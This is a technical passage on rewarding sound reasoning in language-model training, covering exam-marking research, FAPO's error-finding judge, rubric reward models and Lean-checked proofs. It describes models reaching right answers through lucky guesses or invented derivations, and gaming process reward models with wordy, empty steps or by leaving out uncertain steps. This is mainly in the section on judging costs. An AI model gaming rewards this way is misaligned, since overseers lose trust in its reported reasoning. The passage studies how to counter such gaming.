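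## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Scoring stated confidence reduces the reward for a lucky guess only if the model reports low confidence. A correct answer that was recalled and given an invented derivation still gets full credit. To distinguish it from a sound solution, a human or automated grader has to read the response, as examiners do when they give marks for working.

### Marks for working in exams

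Science teachers use two-tier questions to test reasoning without having to read written explanations. The student picks an answer and then picks a reason for it from a second list. *Is it harder to know or to reason?* (Fulmer, Chu and colleagues, 2015) describes the first tier as testing knowledge of a concept and the second as testing reasoning about it. If both lists have four options, a blind guesser earns a quarter of the marks on average when each tier is scored separately, but only a sixteenth when credit is given only for a correct pair.

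Xiao, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Rasch modeling of two-tier multiple choice test*, compared ways of scoring a test of scientific reasoning in four populations and found that no method suited all of them. Pair credit, which requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, reduces false positives but misses students who know the result and can't yet explain it. Scoring the two separately rewards guessing.

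Students can also work backwards from the answer. *Two-tier multiple-choice questions for heat and temperature concepts* (Chu et al., 2018) describes an earlier study in which students chose the reason that followed from their first choice. If only one reason fits each answer, a guesser who does this again gets both parts right one time in four. A language model can do the same by writing a justification for a letter it has already chosen, so a marker has to check that the reasoning is true as well as consistent with the answer.

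Item response theory can allow for a mark in between. In the partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, each extra mark has its own difficulty δ. A respondent of ability θ has these odds of scoring x marks instead of x − 1:

P(x) / P(x − 1) = exp(θ − δₓ)

Suppose a right answer earns one mark if the reasoning is unsound and two if it is sound, and the first mark has a difficulty of 0 and the second a difficulty of 1.

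| Ability θ | Wrong | Right, unsound | Right, sound | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 95% |
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 4% | 26% | 71% | 27% |

Weak respondents get few answers right, and nearly all of those rest on unsound reasoning. The unsound share of correct answers falls as ability rises. *FAPO* found the same pattern when it sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly.

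Examiners are less consistent when they mark working than when they check an answer. In *Item-Level Examiner Agreement*, Massey and Raikes had three or four examiners mark the same set of about 300 scripts in each of five subjects. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (marks look random) to 1 (perfect). Agreement averaged at least 0.95 for multiple-choice and similar questions. For three-mark written answers, it averaged 0.89 in chemistry but only 0.52 in economics. Agreement on the sociology essays was 0.83, higher than on most of the economics questions, although the economics mark scheme was more detailed. Massey and Raikes speculate that a complex scheme may hinder examiners.

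Marking consistency also varies between whole qualifications. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018), in *Marking consistency metrics*, estimated how likely candidates in England are to receive the grade that senior examiners' marks would give. The chance was 96% for one mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature. But in a 1913 study by Starch and Elliott, described in Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking, teachers' marks varied more in mathematics than in English, partly because some teachers took account of a script's poor appearance and others ignored it.

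### Training a judge to find the first error

The training method in *FAPO* (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) gives a small language model the examiner's job. The researchers train this judge in three steps:

1. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer mathematics questions, and the researchers keep the responses with right answers.
2. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model looks for the first error in each response, three times over. The response stays in the training set only if all three attempts agree.
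3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to find the same errors by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for correctly deciding whether a response contains an error and −1 otherwise. If it correctly reports an error but points to the wrong paragraph, it loses the distance between the two paragraphs divided by the length of the response in paragraphs.

If a ten-paragraph response goes wrong in paragraph 3 and the judge names paragraph 7, the judge earns 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The score is reduced because the judge can also make lucky guesses, by saying that there is an error without having found it. The deterrent is fairly mild, since a judge that correctly says "error" here and then names a paragraph at random still earns about 0.7 on average.

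Before this training, the small model caught 98% of the flawed solutions in a test set, but only 69% of its flags were justified. Afterwards it caught 91%, and 88% of its flags were justified, which made it slightly better overall than the larger model that had labelled its training data. The researchers then trained a reasoning model, and got better results with the trained small model as the judge than with the untrained one.

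### How the pressure shifts as accuracy rises

During the main training run, a right answer earns 1 if the judge finds no error in the reasoning and 0 if it finds one, and a wrong answer earns −1. These are the marks of 2, 1 and 0 from the partial credit example with 1 subtracted, so the two scales are equivalent under GRPO.

Let α be the share of a group's rollouts that are right and sound, and β the share that are wrong. The mean reward is α − β. Since a flawed right answer earns 0, its advantage is

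(β − α) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is positive while wrong answers outnumber sound ones and negative once sound ones are in the majority. Here is the effect in groups of eight that each contain two flawed right answers:

| Sound / flawed / wrong | Flawed answer, answer-only reward | Flawed answer, FAPO | Sound answer, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 / 6 | +1.73 | +1.73 | – |
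| 1 / 2 / 5 | +1.29 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| 3 / 2 / 3 | +0.77 | 0 | +1.15 |
| 4 / 2 / 2 | +0.58 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| 6 / 2 / 0 | 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

So the developer doesn't need a schedule, because training rewards any route to the answer while the model mostly fails a question, and only sound ones once it mostly succeeds. The last row is useful because an answer-only reward gives no training signal there, which is how flawed reasoning survived in the run by Wen and colleagues after accuracy had approached 100%.

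The penalty has no effect in the top row. No rollout there is sound, so the group contains only two different rewards, and standardisation removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. A single lucky guess among seven wrong answers still gets the full 2.65.

Unlike the scoring rules in earlier sections, however, FAPO can make working through a problem earn more than guessing where guessing previously earned more. On a scale from 0 to 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0.5, so a blind guess among four options earns 0.125 on average. In the earlier case where working succeeds only 15% of the time, working earns 0.15 if all its successes are sound, and training now favours it (before any division by the standard deviation). If only a third of those successes are sound, working earns 0.10 and guessing still earns more.

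### Training results

*FAPO* compares two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that differ only in the penalty.

| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answer only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics sets and on programming problems, for an average gain of 3.8 points across all six sets. The responses didn't get longer, and performance held up late in training, whereas it dropped noticeably in the ordinary run.

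The flawed share fell by half or more on the AIME, but hardly at all on the four-option questions, where lucky guesses are most common. Training used only mathematics problems, so the model had little chance to learn that guessing a letter is penalized. The Qwen model that measured the flawed share had also labelled the judge's training data, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. Hand checks of 20 right answers per set also found fewer flawed answers, with counts falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7, but these samples are too small to be conclusive.

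### Should flawed answers lose everything from the start?

It seems simpler to treat every right answer with flawed reasoning as wrong. A blind guess would then earn nothing if the judge caught it, and working through the problem would earn more than guessing as long as the reasoning was sometimes sound.

The researchers tried this first, with the large Qwen model as judge. Scores on AIME 2024 ended well above those of an ordinary run but rose more slowly at the beginning. *FAPO* concludes that flawed answers speed up learning while the model can't yet produce sound solutions, but later hold it back by reinforcing unsound reasoning.

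The trial started slowly because groups with no sound rollout are common early in training. If flawed answers count as wrong, all eight rewards in such a group are equal, so it produces no update. How much this loss matters depends on the flaw. A solution that forgets to check that x isn't zero is mostly good mathematics, so reinforcing it probably helps. The model would learn much less from a letter picked at random. The trial used mathematics problems, where blind guesses rarely succeed, so its slow start is weak evidence about multiple-choice questions.

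Further runs with a 7-billion-parameter model favour a harsher penalty than the standard one:

| Penalty for a flawed right answer | Reward it leaves | Sound answers needed per wrong one before flawed answers lose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 1 (standard) | 0 | 1 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

The score was still rising at the harshest setting, and the comparison leaves out the full penalty of 2, so the best value could lie anywhere above 1. On balance, the evidence supports penalizing flawed answers early and fairly heavily, while still giving them a slightly higher reward than wrong ones.

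### A rubric for each problem

FAPO's judge gives each solution a single verdict, flawed or not. Mang and colleagues wanted something closer to an examiner's mark scheme, so they built the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a rubric for each problem, covering the choice of strategy, the calculations, the logical links between steps and the conclusion. The rubric also includes criteria aimed at the flaws they had catalogued, such as a requirement to check the conditions for an operation, and it must be fair to any valid method. Gemini then scores sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to reproduce the scores.

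The rubric model detected flawed solutions with right answers better than two other models did, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. It reached 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a Qwen model given only a list of typical flaws and 0.38 for an existing process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. Of the solutions the rubric model scored 0, 98% were flawed, but so were 18% of those it scored 10.

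Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps with PPO, replacing the 1-or-0 reward with the rubric score. They measured Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with answer-only training and 62.6% with the rubric reward. The usual measure, which checks only the answer, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%.

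The exact verified figures may be inaccurate. Suppose Gemini passes 3% of flawed solutions, in line with its 97% recall in the earlier hand check. If a model produces 100 flawed solutions that reach the right answer to a problem, and Gemini's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. This would inflate both models' scores, and it could inflate the better model's more if that model reaches more right answers. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, but a manual check found no sign that it preferred the rubric-trained model's solutions.

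The kinds of flaw changed too:

| Flaw | Answer-only training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, the flaw most like a lucky guess, fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more chances to make mistakes. They acknowledge that Gemini's ability as a teacher may explain part of the gain, because they didn't test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics. Scoring every step that way would have taken about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

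### When a program can check the proof

In formal logic, a program can replace the judge. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that give some premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. One question gives seven premises about a man called Elian, including that he is sophisticated and that he can't have both good and bad taste. It asks whether he has bad taste, and the premises imply that he doesn't.

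The model considers each of the three possible answers in a separate part of its response. For "true" and "false" it also writes a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The whole response earns a reward for the correct final answer and format. Each part also earns its own reward for a correct verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts (where one is required), and for agreement between verdict, proof and final answer.

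Suppose the right answer is "true" and the model says so, but its proof fails. The response still gets full credit for the answer. The part that argues for "true" gets credit for its verdict but none for the proof or for consistency. Training compares that part's reward with the rewards for the same part in the other rollouts and applies the resulting advantage only to that part's tokens, so a bad proof doesn't count against sound reasoning elsewhere in the response.

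The gain from these extra rewards was small. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 90.0% on six question sets before training, 92.7% after training on answer and format, and 93.7% with the rewards for each part. With 1,700 test questions, a one-point difference could be due to chance. Training with random rewards gave 91.9%, so most of the benefit of ordinary training here depended little on what was rewarded. The full system reached 96.5%, but it also lets the model repair failed proofs during the test. The evidence is stronger for applying each part's reward only to that part. When Chen and colleagues applied each part's advantage to the whole response, accuracy fell to 90.8%, and when they swapped the advantages of "true" and "false", it fell to 72.8%.

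The proof check can't catch a guess of "unknown", because there is nothing to prove in that case and a failed search for a proof doesn't show that none exists. Lean also can't check whether the formal premises mean the same as the original text. No formal translation is available for the question about the pregnant woman.

### What it costs to judge the reasoning

A judge has to process every rollout, and its output is often longer than the rollout. In the 32-billion-parameter run, FAPO's judge generated about 3,200 tokens for each response, while the responses averaged 2,300. It added less than 20% to the training time because it is a small model and runs while other rollouts are still being generated. Process reward models can slow training more. *PRPO* (2026), which combines one with answer checking, reports that adding the process reward model raised the time for a training step from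 46.8 seconds to more than 80.

Judges also make mistakes, and standardising the rewards can magnify the effect. If all eight rollouts reach the right answer by sound reasoning, an answer-only reward gives each an advantage of zero, so they don't change the model. But if FAPO's judge flags one of them over an unsimplified fraction, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. Random false alarms mostly add noise, but a judge that regularly flags brief solutions will teach the model to pad its solutions.

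A more serious problem is that a model can learn to look rigorous without being rigorous. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that rewards for individual steps are noisier than rewards for answers, and that models can collect them with wordy, empty steps. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward once its responses were rephrased, so that much of the gain came from wording. In another study they cover, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward.

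The FAPO researchers had a milder version of this problem when they rewarded the share of steps before the first error. The model began to leave out steps it was unsure of, which produced the jumps in reasoning they wanted to remove. Models can also fool a judge outright. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek did not use a process reward model for R1, partly because such models have their own failures.

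Rhead and colleagues describe how exam boards catch unreliable markers. The boards slip responses that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's work, typically about 5% of the total, and compare the marks. A developer could test a judge the same way, using rollouts that experts have checked. The sample would need fresh rollouts throughout the run, because a judge that was accurate on the model's early responses may be less accurate on later ones.

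### One group of rollouts, scored four ways

The table uses the same eight responses about the pregnant woman. Rollout 1 reasons soundly, rollout 2 picks D at random, and rollout 3 recalls nitrofurantoin and invents a derivation. Suppose rollout 4 also reasons its way to nitrofurantoin but writes the wrong letter in its last line, while rollouts 5 to 8 treat a kidney infection. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage. The rubric scores are made up for illustration, and FAPO's rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

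| Rollout | Answer only | FAPO | Flawed counts as wrong | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sound, right | 1 → +1.29 | 1 → +2.12 | 1 → +2.65 | 1.0 → +1.97 |
| 2: random pick, right | 1 → +1.29 | 0.5 → +0.71 | 0 → −0.38 | 0.1 → −0.66 |
| 3: invented derivation, right | 1 → +1.29 | 0.5 → +0.71 | 0 → −0.38 | 0.3 → −0.07 |
| 4: sound, wrong letter | 0 → −0.77 | 0 → −0.71 | 0 → −0.38 | 0.8 → +1.39 |
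| 5 to 8: unsound, wrong | 0 → −0.77 | 0 → −0.71 | 0 → −0.38 | 0.1 → −0.66 |

FAPO still reinforces the lucky guess, because five rollouts are wrong and only one is sound, but it reinforces the sound response three times as strongly. Only the rubric, of the four, gives rollout 4 credit for its working. Because every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, the rubric also makes rollout 4's wrong final letter more likely. A reward of three parts rubric to one part answer, which Mang and colleagues also tried, would lower rollout 4's advantage to +0.83 and raise the invented derivation's to +0.43.

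All of this assumes a competent judge. If the judge also faults rollout 1, say for omitting a question about allergies, the three right answers earn the same reward again. FAPO then gives exactly the same advantages as answer-only training, and the stricter rule produces no update. If the judge misses the false claims in rollout 3, FAPO gives the invented derivation the same +1.60 as the sound response. To avoid that mistake, the judge has to recognize that a woman with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys probably doesn't have a kidney infection.
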